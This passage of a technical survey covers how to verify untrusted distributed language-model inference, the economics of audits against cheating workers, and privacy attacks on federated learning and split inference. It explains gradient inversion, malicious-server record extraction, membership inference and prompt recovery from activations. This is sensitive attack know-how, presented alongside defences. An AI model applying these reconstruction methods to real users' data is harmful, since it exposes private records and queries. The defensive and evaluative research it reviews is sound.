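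A fingerprint of the final layer cannot show which of eight stages caused a mismatch. According to Shi and colleagues, the company Prime Intellect extended the method to distributed inference in TopLoc v2. When verification fails, TopLoc v2 replays the stages one by one to find the first faulty worker.

### Random projections and shared seeds

Activation-DiFR, one of two methods by Karvonen and colleagues, also compares activations with those of a trusted re-run, but compresses them differently. Both sides use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix $P$, which reduces an activation $a$ of several thousand numbers to a list of, for example, eight. The provider sends $Pa$ with its answer. The verifier computes its own activation $\hat{a}$ in a prefill and measures the distance

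$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert$$

Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large difference between the activations almost always produces a large $d$. The verifier averages $d$ over several tokens and compares the result with a threshold it set from honest runs on various machines.

The tests focused on quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Activation-DiFR needed two output tokens to distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit original almost perfectly. In the hardest test, the provider and the verifier had different graphics cards, and the provider quantized only its key-value cache, to 8 bits. Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token in that test, while TOPLOC needed 32 for the same accuracy.

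The other method, Token-DiFR, looks only at the text. A model normally picks its next token partly at random. The software adds random noise to each token's score and takes the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how much the noise counts. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise and should pick the same token, as they did more than 98 per cent of the time in the tests. When they disagree, the verifier measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for its own. Rounding could plausibly explain totals of 7.29 and 7.31, but not 4.2 and 7.31.

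Token-DiFR adds no work for the provider, but each token carries little information. Detecting 4-bit weights took about 300 tokens, and detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000. The method is therefore suited to checking providers that take the same shortcut in every answer or have made an honest mistake. Karvonen and colleagues designed it to find persistent faults like one they mention, a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone noticed. Averages over thousands of tokens reveal much less about a worker that alters a single answer.

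### TAO's error bounds and disputes

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operator (a single step of calculation, such as one matrix multiplication). Under its procedure, nobody examines the details of a calculation unless someone objects to the result.

1. The model's owner publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and of the sequence of operators, together with the tolerances.
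2. The machine that answers a query posts a fingerprint of the input and the output. A coordinator holds its payment and a deposit.
3. Anyone may re-run the query during a challenge window. If nobody objects in time, the result becomes final and the coordinator pays.
4. If a challenger objects, the machine divides the calculation into several parts and commits itself to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger picks the earliest part whose output lies outside the tolerance, and so accepts everything before it.
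5. They divide that part in the same way until one operator remains. With eight parts per round, a model of 4,096 operators takes four rounds.
6. The coordinator can settle the dispute over that operator with the theoretical rounding limit, which is cheap to calculate. If the limit is too loose to decide, a small committee repeats the step and votes, using a tolerance measured on real hardware.

For language models and similar networks, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. Yao and colleagues attacked their own system with false results designed to stay within the tolerances. Up to 2.4 per cent of the attacks on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model succeeded against the theoretical tolerances. None succeeded against the measured ones, and honest runs never failed the check.

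With TAO, answering a query took only 0.3 per cent longer than usual. That figure excludes the work of the challenger, who must rerun the whole query on comparable hardware. The system is secure only if someone does this often enough, although most reruns will find nothing wrong. TAO was also designed for a single machine that runs the whole model. In a chain, each machine would be responsible for the operators in its own stage, but the search for the earliest faulty part would work the same way.

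### VeriLLM's randomly chosen verifiers

*VeriLLM*, from the company behind Parallax, pays other machines in the network to check the work. Each machine in the chain signs a commitment to the activations it passes on. A public random draw selects verifiers, which re-run the finished text as a prefill and submit a verdict and a few numbers from their own activations. They must commit to these before any verifier reveals its own, so none can skip the work and copy another's. A program on a blockchain checks that the numbers agree within a measured tolerance. Inference and verification jobs look alike, for the same reason that the test requests proposed for Petals are disguised.

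*VeriLLM* aims to do without a trusted majority, but its security argument assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest. A small group drawn from that network can still have a dishonest majority by chance. If 30 per cent of all verifiers are dishonest and five are drawn at random, this happens 16 per cent of the time. *VeriLLM* therefore allows one appeal to a newly drawn group, and argues from game theory that the possibility of an appeal makes honest voting the best strategy. This argument applies only to verifiers who want to earn money, so it does not cover saboteurs.

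*VeriLLM* puts the computation needed for verification at about 1 per cent of that needed for inference, but the calculation is doubtful. It divides the number of prompt tokens by the total number of prompt and answer tokens and sets the result to 0.01, which is correct only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. For a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 200, the same formula gives 33 per cent. It also leaves out the work of processing the answer tokens, which the verifier has to do too. Karvonen and colleagues say that a prefill often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding, so a more realistic estimate for each verifier is between a fifth and a third of the original computing time.

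### Proofs that do not require a re-run

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to let a user without a graphics card check an answer. The provider runs the model, fits polynomials through its activations and sends a short commitment, a value that ties the provider to those activations without revealing them. The user then picks points in layers that strongly influence the output, and the provider reveals the activations at those points with a proof that they match the commitment. For Llama 2, this adds 0.97 per cent to the provider's running time, and the user's check takes 0.12 per cent of the inference time.

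The overhead is very low, but the guarantee is limited. The proof shows that the provider has not changed its activations since committing to them. Baser and colleagues state that it does not show where the activations came from. The method can miss a wrong answer, depending on which points the user asks about, so this part of the guarantee is only statistical. The user must also trust that whoever generated the system's public parameters destroyed the secret used to create them.

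A zero-knowledge proof gives a much stronger guarantee. It shows the user that a particular output came from running a particular model on a particular input, without the provider having to reveal the weights. No tolerance is necessary because the proof covers a version of the model in exact arithmetic, but that version is not the ordinary floating-point program that graphics cards run. Producing the proof is also extremely slow. For zkLLM, a system from 2024, Karvonen and colleagues quote 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. Ong and colleagues give the same number as the time to check the proof. If it is the proving time, an answer of 200 tokens would take about 45 hours to prove. Eight stages that each proved an eighth of the model in parallel would still need about 100 seconds per token. Newer systems are faster, but Baser and colleagues put the proving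 time for large language models at minutes per query.

| Method | How the check works | Whom the user must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Re-run of the finished text | The verifier | 0.26 ms per token for the provider, plus the re-run |
| Activation-DiFR | Re-run of the finished text | The verifier, including its choice of honest reference runs | A few bytes per token, plus the re-run |
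| TAO | Re-run by a challenger, then a dispute over one operator | At least one diligent challenger, the coordinator and most of the committee | 0.3% more time for the provider, plus the challenger's re-run |
| VeriLLM | Re-runs by randomly chosen verifiers | Most verifiers in the network | 1% according to its designers, probably much more |
| TensorCommitments | Proofs about selected activations | Whoever set up the system | 0.97% for the provider, 0.12% for the user |
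| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof of the whole calculation | Nobody who runs the model, but some schemes need a trusted setup | Minutes per query or more |

### Checks before use and audits afterwards

Methods that re-run finished text protect a user only if the client holds the text back until the check is complete. Ong and colleagues measured 81 ms for a validation with the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, so a client could show the answer in blocks of 32 tokens, each a fraction of a second after its last token arrives. In the earlier example of a chain that takes 320 ms per token, the user would wait about ten seconds for the first block, but the checks would add little to the total time.

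The bigger problem is finding a trusted machine to run the check. The machine needs enough memory to hold the whole model, or at least to load one stage after another. If a prefill is three to five times as fast as decoding, checking every answer on trusted machines would take between a fifth and a third of the computing power needed to generate them there. An operator with that much trusted hardware has less reason to use untrusted devices. Most designs therefore check only some of the answers, and many do so after delivery. TAO's challenge window is an audit of this kind unless the user waits for it to close.

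An audit after delivery cannot protect the answer it examines. It can only discourage cheating by threatening a penalty.

### When audits make cheating unprofitable

Suppose an operator audits a randomly chosen share $q$ of all jobs and every audit of a false result exposes the cheat. A worker that cheats on a job gains $g$, such as the electricity it saves, if there is no audit. If there is one, it loses a penalty $L$. Its expected profit from cheating is

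$$(1-q)\,g - qL$$

so cheating does not pay if $qL > (1-q)\,g$. With an audit rate of 5 per cent, the penalty has to be more than 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times the gain. With a rate of 1 per cent it has to be more than 99 times the gain, and with 20 per cent more than four times.

An audit can miss cheating, and in a chain it can also blame the wrong device. If an audit detects cheating and identifies the device responsible with probability $d$, then $qd$ replaces $q$ in the condition. If $d$ is zero, no penalty is large enough to deter cheating. With a 5 per cent audit rate and $d = 0.5$, the penalty has to exceed 39 times the gain from cheating.

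Lin and Zhang propose a way to impose large penalties without requiring a large deposit from newcomers. Each payment stays locked for seven days, and a worker caught cheating loses everything still locked. A worker that does 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 payments at stake. Their condition is slightly stricter than the one above, because they assume that a cheating worker keeps its gain even if an audit exposes it. If audits catch 90 per cent of false results, and cheating on a job gains at most the price of the job, auditing one job in 12,600 is enough. Doubling that rate for safety means auditing the worker about once every three days. Busier workers don't need more frequent audits, because they have more locked payments to lose.

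The worker must not know in advance which jobs the operator will audit. In Lin and Zhang's design, a public random number determines which jobs are audited, and nobody knows the number until the worker has delivered its result and the system has logged a receipt. Anyone can repeat the selection afterwards, so the operator cannot secretly exempt a worker it favours.

False accusations limit how far penalties can go. Let $p$ be the audit rate, $E$ the locked earnings and $r$ the payment for a job. If audits wrongly accuse honest workers with probability $f$, an honest worker loses $pfE$ per job on average. Suppose it will accept losing at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its income, and cheating gains at most the payment $r$. Then two conditions must hold:

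$$pfE \le \varepsilon r \qquad\text{and}\qquad pdE \ge r$$

Dividing one by the other gives $f/d \le \varepsilon$. If workers tolerate a loss of 1 per cent and audits catch 90 per cent of false results, audits may accuse at most 0.9 per cent of honest jobs. More audits, larger penalties or a longer lock do not help, because they increase the honest worker's losses by the same factor as the cheat's. Shi and colleagues' adaptation of SENTINEL to inference rejected most honest runs on two of three models, so it would be useless as a basis for penalties.

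In an unpaid swarm that anyone can join, the operator has no earnings to withhold, and an excluded owner can return under another name.

### Attackers who want damage

The deterrence condition assumes that the gain from cheating is small and that the operator can estimate it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a worker that wants to save electricity. If a job pays one cent, the worker gains at most a cent by cheating, and a penalty of just over 19 cents is enough to deter it when the operator audits 5 per cent of jobs. But if someone would pay 100 dollars to falsify one particular answer, such as advice on which of two companies to buy from, the penalty must exceed 1,900 dollars for a job worth one cent. Since the operator does not know which answers are valuable to an attacker, it would have to set the penalty that high for every job.

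Profit-seeking cheats also have to cheat often, because they gain little from each job. At an audit rate of 5 per cent, a worker that cheats on 100 jobs has a 99.4 per cent chance of having at least one of them audited. A saboteur may need to falsify only one answer, which has a 95 per cent chance of escaping audit. Even if an audit does catch the saboteur, it penalises them only after the user has acted on the answer.

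Newcomers are a particular weakness in Lin and Zhang's scheme, which audits every new worker's first job but asks for a deposit of only about a ninth of one payment. That is enough to deter a worker who cheats to save money, but a saboteur may be willing to lose the deposit and the payment to deliver one false answer. Even auditing every job would not solve this, because the operator would detect attacks only after the damage. Stopping such an attacker requires a sound check before the answer is used.

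### Replaying each stage on its actual input

Soundness is hard to achieve even with a trusted verifier and enough time. Shi and colleagues found that deviations the size of ordinary hardware noise can ruin a model's answers, while in most cases the checks they tested either accept the run or fail to identify the culprit. Yao and colleagues had concluded from their attacks that small deviations within TAO's tolerances do not naturally add up to a wrong result. Their system used 32-bit numbers, whereas Shi and colleagues used bf16, in which honest machines differ more. Both findings may be correct for their own settings, but bf16 is the common format for language models.

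Finding the faulty device is hard partly because a verifier may compare each stage's output with a re-run of the whole model from the prompt. Suppose stage 5 should output 10 but outputs 14, and stage 6 doubles whatever it receives. The re-run gives 10 for stage 5 and 20 for stage 6, but the devices return 14 and 28, so both stages look faulty even though stage 6 is honest. A verifier that checked only stage 6 would blame the wrong device.

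Shi and colleagues discuss replaying each stage on the input it actually received as one remedy. The verifier runs its own copy of stage 6 on 14, gets 28 and clears the machine. Stage 5 fails because its real input should have produced 10. The verifier needs the weights of only one stage at a time, and several verifiers can replay different stages in parallel.

To check a stage by replaying its computation, the verifier has to rebuild the stage's key-value cache, so someone must store all of that stage's input activations since the start of the query. In a model the size of GPT-3, with a prompt and answer totalling 300 tokens, these inputs take up about 7 MB per stage, or about 63 MB for eight stages and the final output. A TOPLOC fingerprint for the same text would take under 3 KB. In Petals, the client already stores these inputs and would only have to keep them until an audit is over.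 Whoever replays them also sees data derived from the user's query.

The records have to be reliable too. If stage 5 could deny having sent 14, stage 6 could not prove that it had received 14. Signatures on every activation, as in *VeriLLM*, prevent this. Two malicious neighbours could still agree on a false record of what passed between them, for example that stage 5 sent the correct 10. But stage 6 would then have signed an output of 28 for an input of 10, and the replay would expose it. Colluding neighbours can therefore shift the blame between themselves but not onto an honest stage.

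Replay does not catch deviations within the tolerance. If a malicious stage stays inside it, the verifier clears that stage along with the honest ones, and a user with a ruined answer has nobody to hold responsible. A system that starts a replay only after the final output fails a check, as TopLoc v2 does, may never start one. Tighter tolerances leave less room for such deviations but lead to more accusations against honest machines with unusual hardware.

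Removing the tolerance would require each stage and its verifier to use the same type of device and software with a fixed order of addition, as in He's experiments. A replay could then expose any deviation. A company that spreads a model over its own identical computers could arrange this, though Yao and colleagues point out that it means giving up the hardware makers' well-tested libraries. A public swarm would have to turn away most volunteers' machines, or sort them into groups with identical hardware and have a machine in the same group check each stage.

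## Private data in gradients, and the defences used in training

A server that can inspect federated updates for signs of poisoning can also search them for the private data used to compute them. A verifier that replays a stage of distributed inference poses a similar privacy risk. The two main defences for federated updates are secure aggregation and differential privacy.

### How a gradient gives away a record

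A gradient describes how to change each weight to reduce the model's error on particular examples, so it depends on those examples. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu et al., 2026) explains the simplest case. Suppose a neuron in the first layer uses ReLU and is active for a record $x$. If the gradient for its bias, a constant added to the weighted sum of its inputs, is $\delta$, then the gradient for its weights is $\delta x$. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the second by the first to get $x$.

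If the record is a person aged 52 with an income of 31,000 and $\delta$ is 0.2, the weight gradient is (10.4, 6.2), with income in thousands. Dividing it by 0.2 gives (52, 31), which is the person's record. Adding a second person, aged 36 with an income of 75,000 and a $\delta$ of 0.6, makes the summed weight gradient (32, 51.2) and the sum of the $\delta$ values 0.8. The division then gives (40, 64), which matches neither person. Large batches make recovery harder because they mix records in this way.

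When no such shortcut exists, the attacker can search for data that would have produced the gradient. If $g^*$ is the gradient the client sent, the attacker looks for an input $x$ and a label $y$ that solve

$$\arg\min_{x,y}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y),\; g^*\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the model's error and $d$ measures the distance between two gradients. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient it would produce, and repeatedly adjusts the noise to bring the two gradients closer together. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trace this method to Zhu and colleagues in 2019, whose public code attacked small, simple networks such as LeNet. Two years later, according to *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), such attacks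 worked only for batches of up to 100 examples.

The attack is also harder when the client takes several local training steps. The client's update is then the sum of gradients computed at successive versions of the model. The attacker knows only the first and last versions, so it has to simulate the steps in between.

### What attackers can recover in 2025 and 2026

A server that follows the protocol now seems to learn little about the pictures used in training. Valadi and colleagues attacked five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with one picture per update and a known label, conditions that favour the attacker. Only Swin-T yielded a picture with recognisable structure. Attacks on three object detectors in their normal training mode failed completely.

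Valadi and colleagues conclude that recovering pictures in this way is unlikely in modern systems. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software, but the team strengthened the attack first. For many networks, the client sends the server running averages of the network's internal values along with the update, and the team found how to calculate the client's own averages from these. With the usual settings, the new running average is nine-tenths the server's old one and one-tenth the client's own average. If the old value was 2.0 and the new one is 2.3, the client's own average was 5.0. The conclusion does not cover attackers who already have a model of what the client's pictures look like, or servers that tamper with the model being trained.

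Text is more exposed. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) attacked the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J from the position of a curious server. With 16 long film reviews mixed into one gradient, the attack scored 76.4 on ROUGE-L, against 31.6 for DAGER, an earlier method. ROUGE-L measures how much of the original wording reappears in the right order, and a perfect match scores 100. The attack still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128, and also when clients took several local steps. Training only a small part of the model does not prevent leaks either. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers text from clients that use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices.

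The attacker can also be another client. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) considers a client that follows the protocol and sees only the shared model. This client compares two successive versions of the model to obtain the average gradient, then subtracts its own contribution. DAGER tests whether a word fits the space of directions that the gradient covers. It fails on such averages because, once the number of tokens reaches the length of the model's activation vectors, the gradient can cover every direction, in which case every word passes the test.

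The new attack works around this limit in stages.

1. It lists the words that occurred in the training texts. In many models, only those words have a non-zero gradient in the table of embeddings.
2. It builds candidate sentences from them, guided by the gradient and by the language model's own sense of what is likely.
3. It accepts a candidate only if the gradients of several of its words are present in the average at about the same strength.
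4. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences and starts again with what remains.

In one test, four other clients contributed 32 short sentences each. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes brought the total to 100. Changing the number of local steps or the learning rate made no difference in 20 configurations.

The 100 per cent precision claimed in the paper's abstract does not hold for long texts. At 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong. The full method also works on only one family of model designs, and recovery falls towards zero as gradients are averaged over more text. Older attacks may be stronger than they appear in the newer paper, because batches and set-ups differed between studies. Shrikanth and colleagues report that SOMP never recovered an exact sentence in their tests, whereas Li and Li report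 perfect scores on film-review sentences from the same dataset with GPT-J and batches of four.

A malicious server can do much more, because it chooses the weights that clients train. In the attack by Diana and colleagues, the server gives all neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases, so each activates at a different threshold. In the example above, suppose one neuron responds to everyone over 30 and another only to those over 50. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves (21.6, 45) and 0.6, and dividing the former by the latter gives the 36-year-old's exact record. The real attack uses a random combination of all features instead of age, and lets the server check whether only one record lies between two thresholds.

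Using 1,000 neurons, Diana and colleagues recovered all 2,048 records of a client's income data in 11 rounds. The best earlier attack of this kind needed 20 rounds, even with helpful information about the data. The client trained a small, fully connected network on all its records at once, which suits the attack. The researchers left tests against privacy defences to future work.

Such findings already influence decisions. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the weights might reveal patient data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. The project used tabular data, so the reassuring results for images would not have settled whether patient data was at risk.

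### Membership inference

An attacker can learn something sensitive without reconstructing any data. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a record they already have was in a client's training set. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with HIV, finding that a patient's record was in the training set reveals that patient's diagnosis.

The attack works because models tend to memorise their training examples and make smaller errors on them. Suppose the error on one patient's record is 0.05, while the error on similar records the model has never seen is typically about 0.60. The attacker would guess that the patient's record was in the training set. In federated learning, the attacker can also track the error from round to round. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between records in the training set and other records widens markedly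 after about 60 rounds. The server can run this test on each client's model, and a curious client can run it on the shared model.

A client may become easier to single out if it uses a defence and others do not. Without any defence, the shared model makes similar errors on a record from the target client and one from another client, because it has learned from both. Bai and colleagues found that when only some clients used a defence, their records looked more like data from outside the federation, but less like the undefended clients' data. An attacker who knows that a patient was treated at one of several hospitals could use this difference to work out which one.

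In one proposed defence, clients with sensitive data form a coalition. In each round, every member trains on only some classes of its data and adds random noise that cancels out in the coalition's sum. The defence reportedly made seven attacks much less effective on three datasets, with little loss of model accuracy. It depends on all coalition members being honest.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation adds noise to each client's value, and the noise cancels when all the values are summed. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret number, called a mask: 5 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. In each pair, the first client adds the mask to its value and the second subtracts it from its own.

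| Client | Value | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 +2 | 11 |
| B | 7 | −5 +6 | 8 |
| C | 9 | −2 −6 | 1 |
| Sum | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The server learns only the sum, provided the masks are random enough. Real protocols therefore draw the masks from a very large range and let the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so every masked value is equally likely. Each pair of clients agrees on one short key and uses it to generate a mask for each weight, so they do not have to send each other millions of masks.

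If C drops out before sending its number, the server's total is 19, but A's and B's numbers add up to only 11. The extra 8 comes from the masks they shared with C, which are 2 and 6. A and B can reveal those two masks, and the server subtracts them.

This repair would let a dishonest server receive C's number, falsely claim that C had dropped out, and ask for C's masks. The server could then compute C's value as 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. To prevent this, a protocol that Google researchers published in 2017 gives each client an additional private mask. For each client, the others help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both. If C's private mask is 3, C sends 1 + 3 = 4, and the server's calculation gives 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 instead of 9.

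In Beskar, a system by Zhang and colleagues, clients do not have to help handle dropouts. A few assisting machines can generate the masks. Each client tells these machines when it takes part, and they send the server only the combined masks of the participating clients. The clients' values remain hidden as long as at least one assisting machine is honest. Beskar also replaces the usual cryptography with methods designed to withstand quantum computers. But Zhang and colleagues assume that even compromised machines follow the protocol.

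A malicious server can get around secure aggregation in several ways. Suppose clients A, B and C submit gradients of 4, 7 and 9, and the server sees only the sum, 20. If it controls A and B, it can subtract their values to get C's. A larger group doesn't prevent this if the server can fill it with fake clients. Even if A and B are honest, the server can send them a model whose neurons never activate, so that their gradients are zero and the sum contains only C's. Clients can prevent this second attack by checking with each other that they all received the same model.

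That check does not help if the server sends every client the same manipulated model. The sum of several clients' gradients is the gradient of one large batch, so the thresholds of Diana and colleagues should in principle separate the records in that batch too, although the server would not know which client each record came from. Secure aggregation also does not stop the curious client described by Shrikanth and colleagues, whose attack needs only the sum.

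### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the sum or from the finished model. In the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, a training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one element and any set $Y$ of possible results,

$$P(M(X) \in Y) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(X') \in Y) + \delta$$

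With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a result that is 1 per cent likely without a person's data is at most 2.7 per cent likely with it. The attacker's guess about that person can therefore improve only slightly.

The usual procedure has three parts.

1. Clip each contribution to a maximum length $C$. If the limit is 5, the values 4, 7 and 9 become 4, 5 and 5, and no client can change the sum by more than 5.
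2. Add random noise to the sum, here 14, with a standard deviation of $zC$. A larger $z$ gives more privacy and less accuracy.
3. Record how much privacy each round has used up, and stop when the total reaches a limit set in advance, the privacy budget.

If $z$ is 1, the noise is about 5, which makes a sum of 14 almost useless. With 10,000 clients the noise in the sum is the same size, so the average is off by only about 0.0005. Real updates require more clients, because the clipping limit applies to the whole update but the noise is added to every weight. For the network of 26.3 million weights in Kuehne-Schlinkert's tests, the total length of the noise would be about 5,100 times the clipping limit. Averaged over 50 organisations, it would still be about 100 times as long as the longest possible average update. Some of this noise cancels over the rounds, but in small federations this protection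 still greatly reduces the model's accuracy.

The accounting matters because every round reveals a little more. If each of $k$ rounds has a guarantee of $\varepsilon$, simple addition gives $k\varepsilon$. A standard theorem gives a lower total in exchange for a small additional failure probability $\delta'$:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

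For 100 rounds with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each and $\delta' = 0.00001$, adding the rounds' values gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 10, and the advanced composition theorem gives about 5.9. Even at 5.9, the probability of an outcome can change by a factor of more than 300, so the formal protection is weak. More precise methods give lower totals, especially if each round uses a small random sample of clients and the attacker does not know which clients were chosen.

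The guarantee's scope depends on what the procedure clips. If it clips the gradient of each record, it protects single records, so a patient with ten records at a hospital has a guarantee ten times weaker, with $\varepsilon = 10$ instead of 1. If it clips each client's whole update, it protects everything that client contributed. Neither version hides general facts that the model learns from many people, such as a link between smoking and cancer.

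Protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it, the server receives the raw updates first. If each client adds enough noise to protect itself alone, clients don't have to trust the server, but the total noise is much larger. For example, if 100 clients each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 50. With secure aggregation, the server never receives an individual update, so each client can add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.5, which gives 5 in the sum. But clients that drop out or secretly leave out their noise weaken the protection for the rest.

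| Defence | Against the server | Against other clients | Against users of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | Hides single updates, not the sum | No | No |
| Noise added by the server | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full noise added by each client | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure aggregation with shared noise | Yes, if enough clients are honest | Yes, if enough clients are honest | Yes, if enough clients are honest |

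In experiments by Shrikanth and colleagues, all 100 sentences remained recoverable after clipping, which shortens a gradient without changing its direction. In the example of the 52-year-old, halving both gradients would give (5.2, 3.1) and 0.1, and dividing the first by the second would still return (52, 31). Adding noise reduced the number of sentences recovered exactly to zero at every level tested. This result is not evidence of a formal guarantee, because an attacker might still recover parts of sentences or infer whether a record was in the training data.

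Kuehne-Schlinkert measured how much noise lowers accuracy on Texas100, a public set of hospital records, using a model trained in one place instead of across a federation. Moderate noise lowered accuracy somewhat and closed only part of the membership leak. Closing it completely lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

### Hiding updates from a server that has to inspect them

Robust aggregation does not work on masked updates because a server can inspect participants' updates only when secure aggregation is not used, as Raj and colleagues note in their survey. If client C sends 900 instead of 9, the server receives only the sum, 911. That total may look wrong, but the server cannot identify which client is responsible or remove the false value.

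To keep updates private while limiting harmful ones, each client can attach a zero-knowledge proof that the norm of its hidden update is within a fixed limit. RoFL, one of the systems covered in the survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, does this. The method amounts to norm clipping without the server seeing the update, so an attacker can still send a harmful update that stays within the limit.

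The server can also divide clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group and apply a robust rule, such as the median, to the group sums. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* notes that its method can be combined with privacy protection in this way. The groups must be small, because the median becomes unreliable once half of them contain a malicious client. If 10 per cent of clients are malicious, 65 per cent of groups of ten contain at least one, compared with 47 per cent of groups of six. But smaller groups give clients less privacy, and Shrikanth and colleagues recovered most of the sentences from a combined gradient of only four clients.

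Two organisations can also divide the server's work between them. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts, for example 9 into 52 and −43, and sends one part to each organisation. Together, the two servers can calculate the distances that Krum needs without either seeing an update. With 1,000 clients, they have to calculate 499,500 distances, each over millions of weights. The clients also have to trust the two organisations not to pool their data.

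Kuehne-Schlinkert's audit avoids the conflict by testing clients with data that belongs to the server. In each round, the server sends a small batch of examples, and every client returns a fingerprint of the gradient that the batch produces on its copy of the model. The fingerprint contains nothing about the client's own data. The audit detected every client that had altered the model in two kinds of active attack, and its fingerprint test flagged no honest clients. But an attacker can pass the test by using an unaltered copy of the model to respond while manipulating another copy. A client that trains the correct model on falsely labelled data would also pass.

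## What intermediate activations reveal about a query

The devices in split inference exchange no gradients, so attacks on federated updates do not apply to them directly. But every stage receives an activation for each token of the prompt and, during decoding, for each token of the answer. In Petals, the server that runs the first stage receives plain embeddings, and it can read both the prompt and the answer by using the public embedding table in reverse. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) omits this case from its experiments because it is trivial. Later stages receive activations that one or more layers have already transformed, so recovering the text requires an attack rather than a simple look-up.

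### Why an activation identifies its input

A later stage never receives the prompt, so the activations must carry everything about it that the rest of the model needs. The early layers could discard details that don't affect the answer, but an activation has ample room to keep them. The version of GPT-2 that Luo and colleagues attacked has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so 16 bits are enough to identify one. Its activation for a single token is 1,280 numbers, or 20,480 bits at two bytes per number. Layers of a language model also add their results to their input instead of replacing it, so much of the original embedding can survive many layers.

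*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that language models almost surely turn different prompts into different activations, meaning that exceptions have probability zero. Even if two patients' questions differ in a single word, their activations differ, so the activations determine the question.

The theorem does not make the prompt easy to recover. It guarantees no minimum distance between two activations, so rounding or added noise could make similar prompts indistinguishable. There are also about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token prompts with GPT-2's vocabulary, far too many to try.

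In most language models, the activation at one position depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker who knows the layers before the split can therefore recover the tokens in order, trying every candidate for each one while keeping the earlier ones fixed. For 100 tokens, this takes at most about five million trials. SipIt, the method of Nikolaou and colleagues, also works token by token but uses gradients to guide the search.

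### Optimisation and trained decoders

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, study images, but their general form of the attacker's problem applies to text as well. Let $F$ stand for the layers before the split and $h$ for the activation the attacker has received. The attacker looks for the input

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\; d\big(F(x),\, h\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

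where $d$ measures the distance between two activations, $R$ penalises implausible inputs and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts. Gradient inversion has the same form, with a gradient in place of the activation. Here the attacker does not have to guess a label, and no other person's data is mixed in.

Suppose a tiny model knows three words, with the embeddings (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 1) for "floor". The layers before the split turn an embedding $(a, b)$ into $(a+b,\, a-b)$. An attacker who receives (1.1, −0.9), slightly off because of rounding, can solve for $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1.0$. The nearest embedding is (0, 1), so the word was "dog". Real layers can't be solved this simply, so the attacker starts with a random guess and adjusts it step by step, as in gradient inversion.

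Alternatively, the attacker can train a decoder $D$, a second network that turns activations back into inputs:

$$D^* = \arg\min_D \sum_{x} d\big(D(F(x)),\, x\big)$$

The sum runs over inputs the attacker already knows, such as public texts. The attacker can train the decoder without knowing the weights of $F$, by sending these inputs through it and recording the outputs. Once trained, the decoder handles each new query in a single pass, but it may fail on inputs unlike its training data. Optimisation takes much longer per query and usually requires the weights, but the attacker can check the result by running the recovered text through the same layers and comparing the activations.

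Membership inference is also possible in split inference, but it threatens the people in the training data rather than the person making the query.

### Recovering prompts without the weights

In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, the attacker runs one stage of a network like Petals and follows the protocol. It does not know the layers on other machines, but it can also join as an ordinary user, send its own prompts and record the activations that reach its stage. This gives it pairs of known tokens and activations.

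Luo and colleagues first compared two sentences that differed only in the fourth word, "dog" in one and "cat" in the other. After one layer, the activations differed strongly at the fourth position and only slightly at the later ones. They describe the activation at position $i$ as

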